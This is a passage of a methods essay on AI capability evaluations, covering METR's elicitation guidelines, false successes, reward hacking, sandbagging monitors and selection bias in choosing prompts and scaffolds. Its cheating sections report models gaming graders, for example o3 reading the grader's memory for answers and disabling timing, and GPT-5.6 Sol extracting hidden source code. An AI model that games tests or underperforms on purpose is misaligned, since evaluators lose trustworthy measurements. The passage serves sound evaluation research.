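In 2024, METR published example guidelines for elicitation that sort failures by how easily further work would fix them. The aim was to estimate what a model could do after a moderate amount of extra elicitation, without making the evaluator do all of it.

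A spurious failure has little to do with the model's underlying ability and has an easy fix that works on almost any task. Bugs, such as a scaffold cutting off the end of the instructions, always count as spurious. The model might also refuse the task, or submit an unchecked answer with most of its token budget left. METR tests for such bad habits by asking whether an attentive person with no expertise in the subject could spot and correct the mistake, and whether the model consistently errs in the same direction.

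A real failure has no obvious fix. For example, the model may misunderstand a difficult technical concept or fail to use something it read earlier in the run. Other failures are trade-offs, where an easy fix for one task may hurt performance on others. For example, a model that checks every step may run out of tokens on a long task, but telling it to hurry could cause careless mistakes elsewhere.

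Evaluators do most of the repair work on development tasks, which they keep separate from the test tasks that produce the final score. The procedure is:

1. Run the model on the development tasks and find the most important causes of failure.
2. Fix every spurious failure.
3. Try to reduce the trade-offs and real failures through training or a better scaffold, without tailoring the changes to these particular tasks.
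4. Repeat until no spurious failures remain and all the major types of failure have had attention. Evaluators may also stop after addressing the top five causes if new types keep appearing.

On the test tasks, evaluators may repair spurious failures and any other type of failure that they decided, during development, to patch. All other failures count as failures. Evaluators write a short explanation of each failed run so that an outside reviewer can check how they classified it.

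METR also lists warning signs that something has gone wrong with a task or with the whole evaluation:

| Warning sign | What may be wrong |
|---|---|
| A much higher score on one task than on others of similar difficulty | The difficulty estimate is wrong, or scores on the task vary a lot |
| Very different scores from identical runs, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 | The instructions are ambiguous, the software sometimes crashes, or a lucky guess scores well |
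| Many failures on easy tasks | Elicitation is weak |
| Some successes on very hard tasks | A lucky guess can earn a high score |
| A lower total after evaluators exclude or repeat some runs | Someone may be gaming the evaluation |
| A much higher score on development tasks than on test tasks | The specification fits the development tasks too closely |

METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It had not yet run a full evaluation this way, or tested whether the three types of failure are distinct in practice. The limit of five causes, for instance, is a practical stopping point that is not based on an experiment.

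METR still uses parts of this approach. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page METR last updated in May 2026, describes the current routine. Staff choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures on a small development set. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger test set, for a total of about 1,000 runs. They often have to restart runs because the infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing. Language models, keyword searches and people flag runs that may involve cheating, and several reviewers check the flagged runs before the scores are settled. METR does not describe any step that counts a failed run as a success.

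Some failures may be deliberate, which is known as sandbagging. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, it searched 81 transcripts with visible reasoning for signs of sandbagging. An automated monitor flagged 7 runs, and human reviewers cleared them all. The monitor had earlier caught 79% of artificial examples, so it could miss real ones. Undetected sandbagging would make a lower bound less useful but would not invalidate it.

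### Repairs at test time

The 2024 guidelines allow three responses to a spurious failure on a test task. The evaluator can fix the problem and rerun the task, correct the mistake by hand and let the run continue, or count the run as a success. METR's main concern was that the evaluation would understate the model's ability, and all three responses make that less likely. But each can also make the evaluation overstate the ability, which would invalidate a lower bound.

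Rerunning a task after a server crash is fine, since the model never had a proper attempt. Doing so is riskier if the model finished the attempt and failed. Suppose that, under a given specification, a model has a 20% chance of passing each task, and it passes 20 of 100. The evaluator blames 30 of the failures on a fault that made no difference, and reruns those tasks. On average, 6 of the 30 will pass, which raises the score to 26%. The evaluator can avoid this by rerunning every task that the fault could have affected, including those the model passed, and replacing all the old results.

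Reviewing only failed runs can raise a capability estimate, as it did in METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that METR predicts the model will complete half the time. Reviewers examined failed runs and found seven problematic tasks, some of which were ambiguous or assumed tools the model lacked. Excluding them raised the estimate from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR called this procedure "highly biased" because it investigated only failures, so a task that was too easy because of a fault would have stayed in.

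If a person corrects a mistake during a run, the score measures the model and the helper together. It is a lower bound on what the actor can do only if the actor would give the same help. An actor who watches each run plausibly would, since spurious mistakes are supposed to be obvious to a non-expert. This is much less plausible for a model acting alone, or for someone running hundreds of copies at once. The helper may also reveal more than intended, because correcting one step suggests that the others were right.

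Changing the prompt or scaffold creates a new specification, with its own p(s). The evaluator has to run it on all the tasks. If failures on held-out tasks prompted the change, those tasks are no longer held out.

Counting a refusal as a success assumes that the model could have done the task, which is what the evaluation is supposed to show. If a model passes 26 of 100 tasks, refuses 10 and fails 64, counting the refusals as successes raises its score from 26% to 36%. But if it would have solved the refused tasks at the same rate as the others, about 29%, it would have gained only about 3 passes. The assumption is unsafe because a model can still fail when it doesn't refuse, as gpt-oss did when it fell short of experts on some biology work after it had almost stopped refusing.

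The 36% figure is the highest score the model could have achieved if refusals were the only thing stopping it on those 10 tasks, so it can help argue for an upper bound on the model's capability. For a lower bound, the evaluator should either remove the refusals and rerun all the tasks or leave the score at 26%.

### Memorised answers and faulty graders

METR's guidelines are more cautious about correcting successes than failures. For a suspected false success, METR recommends altering and rerunning the task only if there is a clear bug or a new human test shows that the task has become significantly easier. It worries that evaluators could lower a model's score by dismissing inconvenient successes. This caution is sensible when a developer wants its model to look safe, but it can leave doubtful passes in the score. An evaluator can address both concerns by publishing the score with and without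 the doubtful passes, and computing the lower bound from the score without them.

Memorisation is one source of false successes. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) describes a hacking task in which a model had to extract a secret string from a file. The model wrote a command and the output it expected, including the correct string, then submitted that string without accessing the file. The task had evidently been in its training data. The pass shows that the model remembers one public puzzle, which would be of little use against a new target.

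According to METR's guidelines, evidence of memorisation includes long verbatim passages from a known solution, or a high score despite poor reasoning. A surprisingly high score alone is weaker evidence and does not prove memorisation. METR recommends excluding a memorised task and recalculating the weights of the rest. Evaluators can also check for memorisation by changing details such as file names or the secret string and running the task again. Gekker and colleagues recommend randomising such details, but warn that capable models may work out what has changed.

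Graders can also give high scores to systems that haven't done the task. In another case that Gekker and colleagues cite, a debugging task scored a system on whether its output matched the contents of a file. The system deleted the file and returned an empty string, which earned a nearly perfect score. The researchers advise evaluators to map out all the outputs that would pass, to be confident that no way of passing is easier than the intended one.

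Whether a pass is false sometimes depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. METR (2025) ran an AI agent on a small set of real software tasks and found that its code often passed all the automated tests but very rarely passed manual review. Many of those passes would be false if the claim were about replacing professional programmers, but untidy code might be good enough for an attack program that only has to work once. The evaluator should decide what counts as a false pass when writing the scoring rule, before seeing which choice gives the preferred score.

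### Cheating

A model may also exploit the test. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a task in which OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program whose output the grader would compare with a correct answer. The program searched the grader's memory for the correct answer and returned it instead of doing the calculation. It also disabled part of the timing mechanism, so the program appeared extremely fast.

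METR found cheating in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a set of software and reasoning tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, cheating was more than 43 times as common, and on one task o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests the higher rate may be because the model could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, though those tasks were also harder and used different scaffolding. Many of the attempts to cheat failed, so the share of runs with cheating is higher than the share of false successes.

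Instructions in the prompt did not stop o3 from planning to cheat. METR added various instructions to the prompt for one task and ran each version 20 times. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports some of the results: o3 planned to cheat in 16 runs (80%) with the original prompt, and in 19 (95%) when the prompt asked it to use only methods the task's designer likely intended. With so few runs, the increase may be chance.

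Evaluators therefore need ways of detecting it. METR tried two on a set of RE-Bench runs by an older Claude model: reading runs with unusually high scores, and having a language model review the transcripts. Both methods found the same two cases. The first found one more that the second had missed, and the second found two that the first had missed. If the methods miss cases independently, a standard estimate of the total multiplies the number each one found and divides by the number they both found:

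3 × 4 / 2 = 6

METR had found five cases, which suggests that both methods missed at least one more. This estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. The true total may well be higher, since both methods are likely to miss subtle cases. METR warned that it might have significantly underestimated the amount of cheating.

Automated reviewers have become more useful since then. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for cheating on programming tasks, compared language-model judges, hidden tests and a check for edited test files with human review. The judges were highly effective at detecting cheating in unambiguous cases, and adding hidden tests improved detection very little. METR's monitor flagged 27 of 385 GPT-5.1-Codex-Max runs, and reviewers confirmed 14 of them as cheating. The monitor had caught 95% of known examples from other models, but that doesn't show how well it would detect new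 methods of cheating.

The model cheated in those 14 runs, which made up less than 4% of the total. Marking them as failures lowered its estimated time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes.

The effect was far larger for GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model. In June, METR (2026) reported that Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any other public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR's estimate of Sol's time horizon depended on how it scored such runs:

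| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | — |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models on software and research tasks, but based that conclusion on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend.

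Discarding the runs in which the model cheated left METR with no data on several informative long tasks. It can also bias a simple success rate. Suppose a model honestly solves 20 of 100 tasks, cheats on 20 others, and fails 60. Counting the cheating as failure gives 20%, discarding it gives 25%, and counting it as success gives 40%. The 25% figure is unbiased only if the model would have solved the tasks it cheated on at the same rate as the others. If it cheated mostly on tasks it couldn't solve, 25% is too high.

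For a lower bound, the evaluator should count cheating as failure, because the model didn't demonstrate the intended skill in those runs. Even the 5 hours at the bottom of Sol's first interval would be too high if reviewers had missed much of the cheating. An evaluator arguing for an upper bound should instead count all successful cheating as legitimate, as METR did with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Doing this and removing the seven faulty tasks gave about 5 hours 15 minutes, which METR still considered far from concerning.

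Cheating can also be evidence of a different dangerous capability. A model that breaks into the grader to steal an answer has shown some hacking skill, even if the task was about machine learning. The evaluator should report that separately and leave it out of the success rate.

### Correcting the score for false successes

If the evaluator knows how often the grader passes runs that should fail, simple algebra gives the true rate. Let f be the share of failed runs that the grader wrongly passes. The observed rate consists of the real successes plus that share of the failures:

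observed = p + (1 − p) × f

Solving for p gives:

p = (observed − f) / (1 − f)

With an observed rate of 0.30 and f = 0.05, p is 0.25 / 0.95, or about 0.26. On 100 tasks, about 26 of the 30 passes would be real and 4 would be false.

An evaluator who can read all 30 passes and identify the 4 false ones can subtract them without using the formula. The formula helps when there are too many passes to read, or when f is known from elsewhere. On a multiple-choice test with four options per question, random guessing gives f = 0.25, and the formula corrects an observed score of 0.40 to 0.20. A model that can eliminate some of the wrong options will guess right more often, so its true rate for the same score would be below 0.20.

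In the formula, f is the share of real failures that were recorded as passes, which is easy to confuse with the share of recorded passes that are false. In the example above, 4 of the 74 real failures were recorded as passes, so f is about 5%. Those 4 are also 13% of the 30 recorded passes, and using 13% for f would put the true rate at 0.19 instead of 0.26.

To estimate f, the evaluator can give the grader solutions known to be wrong. If the grader rejects all of 60 such solutions, the 95% upper confidence limit on f is about 0.05, because a grader that wrongly passes 5% of failures has roughly a 5% chance of rejecting 60 in a row. The evaluator should use this upper limit on f when calculating a lower bound on p. The observed score is also uncertain, so the combined chance that either limit is wrong must stay within the permitted 5%. The wrong solutions must also resemble what models submit,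 and a person writing them may not think to include one that searches the grader's memory.

The grader may also fail some runs that really succeeded. The true rate is then higher than the formula gives, so the result is still a lower bound.

False successes add up when the evaluator allows several attempts at each task. If each failed attempt has an independent 5% chance of being wrongly scored as a pass, a model that can't do any of the tasks will still appear to pass about 40% of them with ten attempts at each. The percentage may be lower because the same flaw often affects every attempt at a task. The evaluator should still check passes from repeated attempts with particular care.

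### How false successes distort the choice of specification

Different specifications can have different values of f. METR believes that the prompts in a scaffold and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. Picking the specification with the highest score therefore favors specifications that lead to more false successes.

Suppose specification A has a true success rate of 0.25 and f = 0.02, while specification B has a true rate of only 0.20 but f = 0.15. Their expected scores are:

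A: 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.02 = 0.265

B: 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.15 = 0.32

B gets the higher observed score although it is worse at the task. Applying the same correction to both doesn't change their order. With f = 0.05 for both, A would come out at 0.23 and B at 0.28. Ranking them correctly requires a separate value of f for each.

Adding more tasks would not help either. It reduces selection bias that comes from chance, but here it makes the evaluator more certain to choose B. Scoring B on held-out tasks with the same kind of grader would again give about 0.32. The problem can also build up during development, since an evaluator who keeps every prompt change that raises the score may keep changes that make the model cheat more.

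The evaluator therefore has to check the passes of each leading specification before choosing between them. On 100 tasks, about 12 of B's 32 passes would be false, compared with one or two of A's 26 or 27.

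## Why the best score on a small test set is too high

Even when every recorded pass is genuine, the highest of several scores tends to be too high. Suppose an evaluator tries two specifications on a single task, and each has a 50% chance of passing. Each score is either 0 or 1 and averages 0.5, so neither is biased. But the higher score is 0 only when both specifications fail, which happens a quarter of the time. It therefore averages 0.75, although both true success rates are 0.5.

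This selection bias is also called the winner's curse, because the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same problem in decision analysis, where an analyst ranks options by uncertain estimates and picks the top one.

### The argument in words and in symbols

Let s* be the specification with the highest true success rate. The top score on a set of tasks is never lower than the score of s*, and it is higher whenever another specification scores higher than s* by chance. Averaged over all the sets of tasks the evaluator might have drawn, the top score is therefore at least as high as the average score of s*, which is the true success rate of s*.

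In symbols, let X(s) be the score of specification s on n tasks. Each score is unbiased, so its expected value E[X(s)] equals p(s). On every set of tasks:

max X(s) ≥ X(s*)

Taking the expected value of both sides gives:

E[max X(s)] ≥ E[X(s*)] = p(s*) = max p(s)

The expected value of the top score is at least as high as the highest expected score of any single specification. Van Hasselt (2013) proves this in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* and shows that the two are equal only if the best specification always gets the top score. If chance can ever put another specification ahead, the top score is too high on average. This holds even if the errors are dependent or differ in size.

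The selection bias can be even larger than this inequality suggests. If ŝ is the specification that wins, its true rate may be below that of s*, so:

E[X(ŝ) − p(ŝ)] ≥ E[max X(s)] − max p(s) ≥ 0

The left-hand side is the selection bias, the gap between the winning specification's score on the test set and its true score. It matters if the evaluator reports a bound for that specification.

### Twenty equal specifications on 40 tasks

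Suppose the evaluator in the invented case uses 40 of the 100 tasks to choose among the 20 specifications and keeps the other 60 unused. Suppose also that all 20 specifications have a true success rate of 0.30, so there is nothing to choose between them. With one run per task, the standard error of each score is:

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 40) ≈ 0.072

If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the expected best score is the true rate plus a multiple of the standard error. The multiple, κ, is the expected maximum of K draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Smith and Winkler's example, which EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* quotes, has three options that are all worth exactly zero and estimates with a standard deviation of 1. The best estimate averages 0.85, so κ is 0.85 for K = 3. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give 1.03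 for K = 4 and 1.77 for K = 16. For K = 20 it is about 1.87, so the expected best score is:

0.30 + 1.87 × 0.072 ≈ 0.435

The best of the 20 candidates would typically score about 0.43 or 0.44, even though each has a true pass rate of 0.30. Any one candidate has only a 6% chance of passing 17 or more of the 40 tasks, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does is 73%.

The bias also invalidates an ordinary confidence bound. Suppose the evaluator computes a lower bound for each score with a method that sets the bound too high 5% of the time. The chance that at least one of 20 independent bounds is too high is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The highest score also has the highest bound, so an evaluator who reports its "95%" bound will be wrong about 64% of the time.

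The expected best score depends on the number of specifications and the number of tasks:

| Specifications tried | κ | Expected best score, 40 tasks | 100 tasks | 400 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.36 |

The bias grows slowly with the number of specifications. It is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks.

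According to van Hasselt, the overestimate is largest when the candidates have equal true rates and independent errors. If one specification had a true rate of 0.60 and the other 19 stayed at 0.30, it would nearly always score highest, and its score would be almost unbiased. Smith and Winkler's correction to their paper (2007) replaced some wrong figures but confirmed that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart.

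Most real searches fall between these extremes, with some candidates truly better than others and some merely luckier. Hu and Tang model this by letting the true rates vary as well. If d is the standard deviation of the true rates and e is the standard error of each score, their result for independent errors is:

selection bias = κ × e² / √(d² + e²)

With d = 0.05 and e = 0.072, the bias for 20 specifications is about 0.11. The highest-scoring specification would score 0.46 on average and have a true rate of about 0.35. It would be better than the average candidate, but more than two-thirds of its apparent improvement would be luck.

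### Differences between tasks and randomness between runs

A score is uncertain for two reasons. The evaluator might have drawn easier or harder tasks, and the model might have done better or worse on the same tasks in another run. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows that the variances from these two sources add up. For a specification run r times on each of n tasks:

standard error = √((task variance + run variance / r) / n)

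Task variance measures how much the chance of success differs from task to task. Run variance measures how much the result of a single run varies on a given task, averaged over tasks. For pass-or-fail tasks the two add up to p(1 − p), which is 0.21 in the example. Suppose 0.12 of this is task variance and 0.09 is run variance. With one run per task, the standard error is 0.072, as before. With five, it is:

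√((0.12 + 0.09 / 5) / 40) ≈ 0.059

Using five times as much computing reduced the standard error by less than a fifth. More runs cannot reduce it below √(0.12 / 40), or about 0.055, because every run uses the same 40 tasks.

An evaluator can easily mistake 40 tasks with five runs each for 200 independent results, which would give a standard error of 0.032, little more than half the correct figure. Miller recommends averaging the runs on each task first, then computing the standard error from those averages.

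Making the model's output less random doesn't solve the problem either. In Miller's example of a true-or-false test, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. If the tester makes the model always give its likelier answer, run variance disappears, but task variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for a single run stays the same, and extra runs can no longer reduce it.

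Related tasks add less information than unrelated ones. DROP, a reading test, asks many questions about each passage, and Miller found that the standard error of a model's score tripled when he accounted for this grouping. An evaluator whose 40 hacking tasks come from only eight vulnerable programs may have the same problem.

### When the specifications share their tasks

The 0.435 figure assumes independent errors, as if each specification had its own set of 40 tasks. In practice, all 20 usually run on the same tasks. If they also find the same tasks hard, an easy set raises every score by the same amount and has no effect on which one wins. Only run noise then drives the selection. With one run per task, its standard error is √(0.09 / 40), or 0.047, and the expected best score is:

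0.30 + 1.87 × 0.047 ≈ 0.39

Repeated runs help much more here. Running each task five times reduces the run noise to 0.021 and the expected best score to 0.34, so the selection bias falls from 0.09 to 0.04.

Luck in the choice of tasks still affects the winning score, though it no longer affects which specification wins. If the 40 tasks are one standard error (0.055) easier than the population, all 20 scores rise together, and the expected best score is about 0.44 with one run per task. A valid lower bound has to allow for this error as well as for the selection bias.

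*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on shared questions and found that run noise in the difference between two models was typically larger than task noise. On MATH500, a set of maths problems, the task part of the standard error was usually less than half the run part. In a comparison of two training runs that started from the same model, the task part was about a sixth of the run part.

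Wang compared models, so these ratios may not carry over to specifications. A model probably struggles with much the same tasks under two prompts that differ only in wording. Adding a web browser may make a different set of tasks easy, and the specification's rank then depends on which tasks were chosen. With 20 equal candidates and one run per task, the expected best score would usually lie between 0.39 and 0.435.

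### How large the bias is in language-model evaluations

Measurements from ordinary benchmarks show how much these effects matter, although none of the following studies tested a dangerous capability. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) studied a groundedness task, in which a panel of three AI agents judges whether a text supports a claim. An automated search rewrote the agents' prompts. Two of the resulting versions each got 16 of 24 development examples right, so the development score gave no reason to prefer either. On 120 held-out examples, one scored 59.2% and the other 50.8%. The original prompts scored 53.3%, so an evaluator who chose between the tied versions at random could have picked one that did worse than the original.

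Selection bias does not explain all of the drop from 66.7% on the development examples. The original prompts' score also fell, from 62.5% to 53.3%, although they had not been selected for a high score. The 24 development examples may have been easier, which would have raised all the scores. Variation between runs could also explain part of the 8.3-point difference, since repeated tests of the original prompts on 120 examples varied by about 3.3 points. The 59.2% score was itself the best of eight held-out scores. Ji treats the winning rewrite as promising but exploratory, because its advantage over the original was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the seven alternatives tested.

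Hu and Tang measured the bias in a longer search. They had open-weight Qwen models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small selection set, which stayed the same throughout. The researchers checked the results on 600 held-out items. With 16 selection items, the final selection score was 13 to 20 points above held-out accuracy. With 256 items, the excess was 1 to 5 points. This roughly fits the square-root rule, under which 16 times as many items should cut the bias to a quarter, or about 3 to 5 points.

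The selection score was also too high when the search started from good instructions, which left little room for real improvement. With 16 items and a newer Qwen model, the selection score rose by 12.5 points on one task and 14.1 on another, while held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points on the first and did not change on the second. Hu and Tang also tested GEPA, a tool that improves prompts automatically, with a strong starting prompt and 16 items. Its validation score rose by 25 points on both tasks, but held-out accuracy rose by only 1.6 and 4.1 points. These experiments used fairly small models and changed only instructions. Hu and Tang expect more noise between runs, and so a larger bias, in tasks where a model takes many steps.

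Larger test sets produce smaller errors. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for better prompts for 11 open-weight models on maths and law questions. The best prompt's own score was on average 1 to 3 points above their reference value. Some of that gap may not be selection bias, because the reference is a weighted average over several good prompts, not the true score of the best-scoring one.

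*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen et al., 2026) estimated the bias in top scores on public leaderboards by repeatedly resampling the tasks and reranking the entries. Across 14 benchmarks, the top score was between 0.09 and 3.86 points too high. On SWE-bench Verified, which had 173 entries and 500 software tasks, the two tied leaders scored 79.2%, an estimated 0.9 points too high. If the entries had been equally good and had independent errors, the formula for κ would give a bias of nearly 5 points. The much smaller estimate shows how much shared tasks and real differences in ability can reduce the bias.

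A bias of 0.9 points can still change which system appears to be ahead. Seven of the 13 increases in the SWE-bench Verified record in 2025 were smaller than that. But a bias of this size would explain very little of the 29-point gap between Pimpale and colleagues' simple scaffold and the best public scaffold on the same benchmark. Selection bias is a serious problem for small gains on small test sets, but it matters little for a gap this large on several hundred tasks.

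### Search that nobody records

The size of the overestimate depends on how many specifications the evaluator tried, which may be far more than the final report lists. Van Hasselt points out that researchers who tune a system by hand and report its best result have also taken a maximum. Suppose an evaluator tries 15 prompts informally, discards them, and then reports the best of five more. Based on the report alone, the expected best score on 40 tasks is 0.38. But if the evaluator would have reported one of the early prompts had it scored higher than those five, the result is the best of 20, and the expected best score is 0.435.

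A prompt can contribute to the bias even if nobody finishes testing it. Suppose the evaluator runs 20 equally good prompts on the first 10 tasks, then runs only the top scorer on the other 30. On average, the top scorer passes about 5.8 of the first 10 tasks, against 3 for a typical prompt. It passes an average of 9 of the remaining 30, for a total of about 14.8 out of 40, or 0.37. This score is 7 percentage points too high, yet the records may contain complete results for just one specification and no sign of a search.

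Reruns have the same effect if the evaluator keeps the best one. The best of five runs of a single specification on the same 40 tasks averages about 0.355, while the average of the five is unbiased. Suppose the evaluator runs 20 equally good specifications five times each, and the same tasks are hard under all of them. Choosing the specification with the best average gives an expected score of 0.34, while choosing the best of the 100 individual results gives 0.42 with the same amount of compute.

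Choices about the analysis can also inflate the best score. If an evaluator tries five prompts, considers two scoring rules for each, and can either exclude crashed runs or count them as failures, there are 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 possible scores. The best of these will tend to be too high if the evaluator picks the combination after seeing the results, though it will be less inflated than the best of 20 independent scores because the scores will be highly correlated. Stopping as soon as a score looks high enough also favours lucky results. A choice adds no selection bias if the evaluator would have made it whatever the scores were, as when they leave out a tool that the actor could not use.

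Readers can't easily correct for a search that the report leaves out. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) cites a documented case in which Meta tested 27 variants of its Llama 4 model on a public ranking platform and released the best. The resulting bias depends on how strongly the variants' scores are correlated. Under the correlations the paper considers, 27 similar variants need the same statistical correction as 5 to 19 independent ones.

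Outsiders don't know how many variants there were or how correlated their scores were, so Yang and Chen ask how many hidden variants it would take to make a published lead statistically insignificant. On the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, the top model led its comparator by 2.61 standard errors, which is significant by an ordinary test. The lead would no longer be significant if there were 20 hidden variants whose scores had a correlation of 0.56. The scores in the invented example have almost the same correlation, 0.12 / 0.21 ≈ 0.57, when the same tasks are hard under each specification.

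Yang and Chen examined 394 claims that one model was better than the model ranked next to it on the leaderboard, and found that 391 lacked statistical support even before any correction for selection. The typical lead was only 0.17 standard errors. Their audit shows how little information a published score contains when readers don't know how the developer chose what to submit. It doesn't show that any developer on that leaderboard hid a search, and comparing two models is different from setting a lower bound on one model's success rate.

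Even a complete count of specifications may not be enough. An evaluator who reads the failures on 40 tasks, rewrites the prompt to prevent them, and reruns the same tasks is creating candidates in response to the data. The formula for κ assumes the candidates were fixed beforehand, and Yang and Chen exclude this kind of search from their guarantees. In Hu and Tang's experiments, the bias built up over the first few rounds. After 11 to 20 rounds, it averaged 13.6 points with 16 items, 7.2 with 64, and 1.7 with 256. Hu and Tang could not tell from the search records how much bias had built up, so they measured it on items the search had never used.

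## Selecting on some tasks and reporting on others

Selection bias arises because the evaluator uses the same tasks to choose a specification and to score it. The simplest remedy is to choose the specification on a set of development tasks and score the chosen one on held-out tasks that nobody has used before. The held-out score is then unbiased, and an ordinary lower confidence bound is valid no matter how long or unsystematic the search was.

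### The held-out procedure

1. **Define the task population.** Write down what the tasks stand for (for example, break-ins to small company networks that would take an expert up to eight hours) and how they were drawn. The bound will apply to this population only.
2. **Split the tasks at random, keeping related tasks together.** If five tasks use the same vulnerable program, all five go to the same side.
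3. **Choose on the development tasks.** The evaluator may search in any way, including reading failures, rewriting prompts and repairing the scaffold.
4. **Freeze the specification.** Record the model version and every element of the specification, along with how to treat crashed runs and how to compute the bound.
5. **Score the frozen specification once on the held-out tasks.**
6. **Compute a one-sided lower confidence bound** from the held-out results alone.

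The evaluator keeps related tasks in the same set because a search can overfit to the quirks of one program. A prompt that mentions an unusual login page would help on other tasks that use the page, but not on new programs. If the evaluator splits those tasks between the selection and held-out sets, the held-out score will be too high for the population the bound is supposed to describe.

In the invented case, the evaluator uses 40 of the 100 tasks for development and holds out the other 60. The best of the 20 specifications passes 17 of the 40 development tasks (0.425) and 18 of the 60 held-out tasks (0.30). This drop is expected, since 20 specifications with true pass rates of 0.30 would typically produce a best score of about 0.435 on 40 tasks.

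Pooling the results from both sets of tasks would include the luck that helped this specification get selected. The total of 35 passes out of 100 would give a 95% lower bound of 0.27, but 17 of those passes come from the tasks on which it was selected for scoring well.

### Why the selection does not invalidate the bound

Suppose the development results lead the evaluator to choose specification s. The held-out tasks played no part in that choice, so the number of them that s passes has the same distribution as if the evaluator had picked s at the outset. A 95% bound is therefore too high at most 5% of the time when s wins, and the same holds for every other possible winner. Writing ŝ for the winner and L for the bound:

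P(L ≤ p(ŝ)) = Σ P(ŝ = s) × P(L ≤ p(s), given that ŝ = s) ≥ Σ P(ŝ = s) × 0.95 = 0.95

This argument holds whether the evaluator tried 20 specifications or 20,000, even if they designed each one after seeing how the last one failed. *Post-Selection Distributional Model Evaluation* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) proves the corresponding result for any rule that selects on one part of the data and estimates on the other.

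The argument requires the held-out tasks to be independent of the choice. A random split achieves this if the 100 tasks are independent draws from the population. Independence is lost if the person writing the prompts has read the held-out tasks, or if an automated search has access to the folder that contains them.

### Two formulas for the lower bound

The exact binomial bound, also called the Clopper–Pearson bound, asks how low the true rate could be before the observed result became too surprising. For x passes in n tasks and a permitted error rate α, L is the value of p that solves:

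Σ (from i = x to n) C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i) = α

The left-hand side is the chance of passing x or more tasks. With 18 passes out of 60 and α = 0.05, L is about 0.20. If the true pass rate were exactly 0.20, the specification would pass 18 or more tasks only about 4% of the time.

The Hoeffding bound subtracts a fixed margin from the observed score:

L = x/n − √(ln(1/α) / (2n)) = 0.30 − √(3.00 / 120) ≈ 0.14

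Both formulas require the tasks to be independent draws from the population. The exact bound also needs a single pass-or-fail result for each task. A task with ten attempts meets this condition if the evaluator counts it as passed when any attempt succeeds. Hoeffding's bound works for any score between 0 and 1, including partial credit or the average of five runs. The exact bound is the better choice for pass-or-fail tasks because Hoeffding's bound gives a lower value, since its margin has to cover the most variable scores possible.

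Hoeffding's inequality allows fractional scores, which helps when tasks are related. Suppose the 60 held-out tasks come from 30 programs, with two tasks each. The evaluator can average the two results for each program and treat the 30 averages as independent scores. The margin rises to 0.22, which leaves a bound of about 0.08. If the tasks came from only 12 programs, the margin would be 0.35 and the bound would be zero.

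#### Intervals for small samples

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, used simulations to compare confidence intervals for evaluations with 15 to 100 items. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the observed results, were overconfident in nearly every case, and Arawjo strongly advises against using them for fewer than 100 items. When two systems answered the same pass-or-fail items, no bootstrap interval for the difference between the systems reached its stated coverage, even with 100 items. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

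For a pass-or-fail score, Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval, which uses a normal approximation. Its one-sided version gives a lower bound of 0.213 for 18 passes out of 60, slightly above the exact bound. If the true rate were 0.210, the specification would pass at least 18 of the 60 tasks 6.4% of the time, and each time the Wilson bound would be above the true rate. The Wilson interval is a sensible choice when the error rate only needs to be about right on average, but an evaluator who promises an error rate of at most 5% should use the exact bound.

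All these methods assume the pass marks are correct. Arawjo found that treating a language model's grades as human grades can produce false findings even when the two agree closely. To correct for this, Arawjo suggests prediction-powered inference, in which people grade a random sample of the items and the differences between their grades and the model's are used to estimate the model's bias. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human grades for this.

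### A split used to choose prompts

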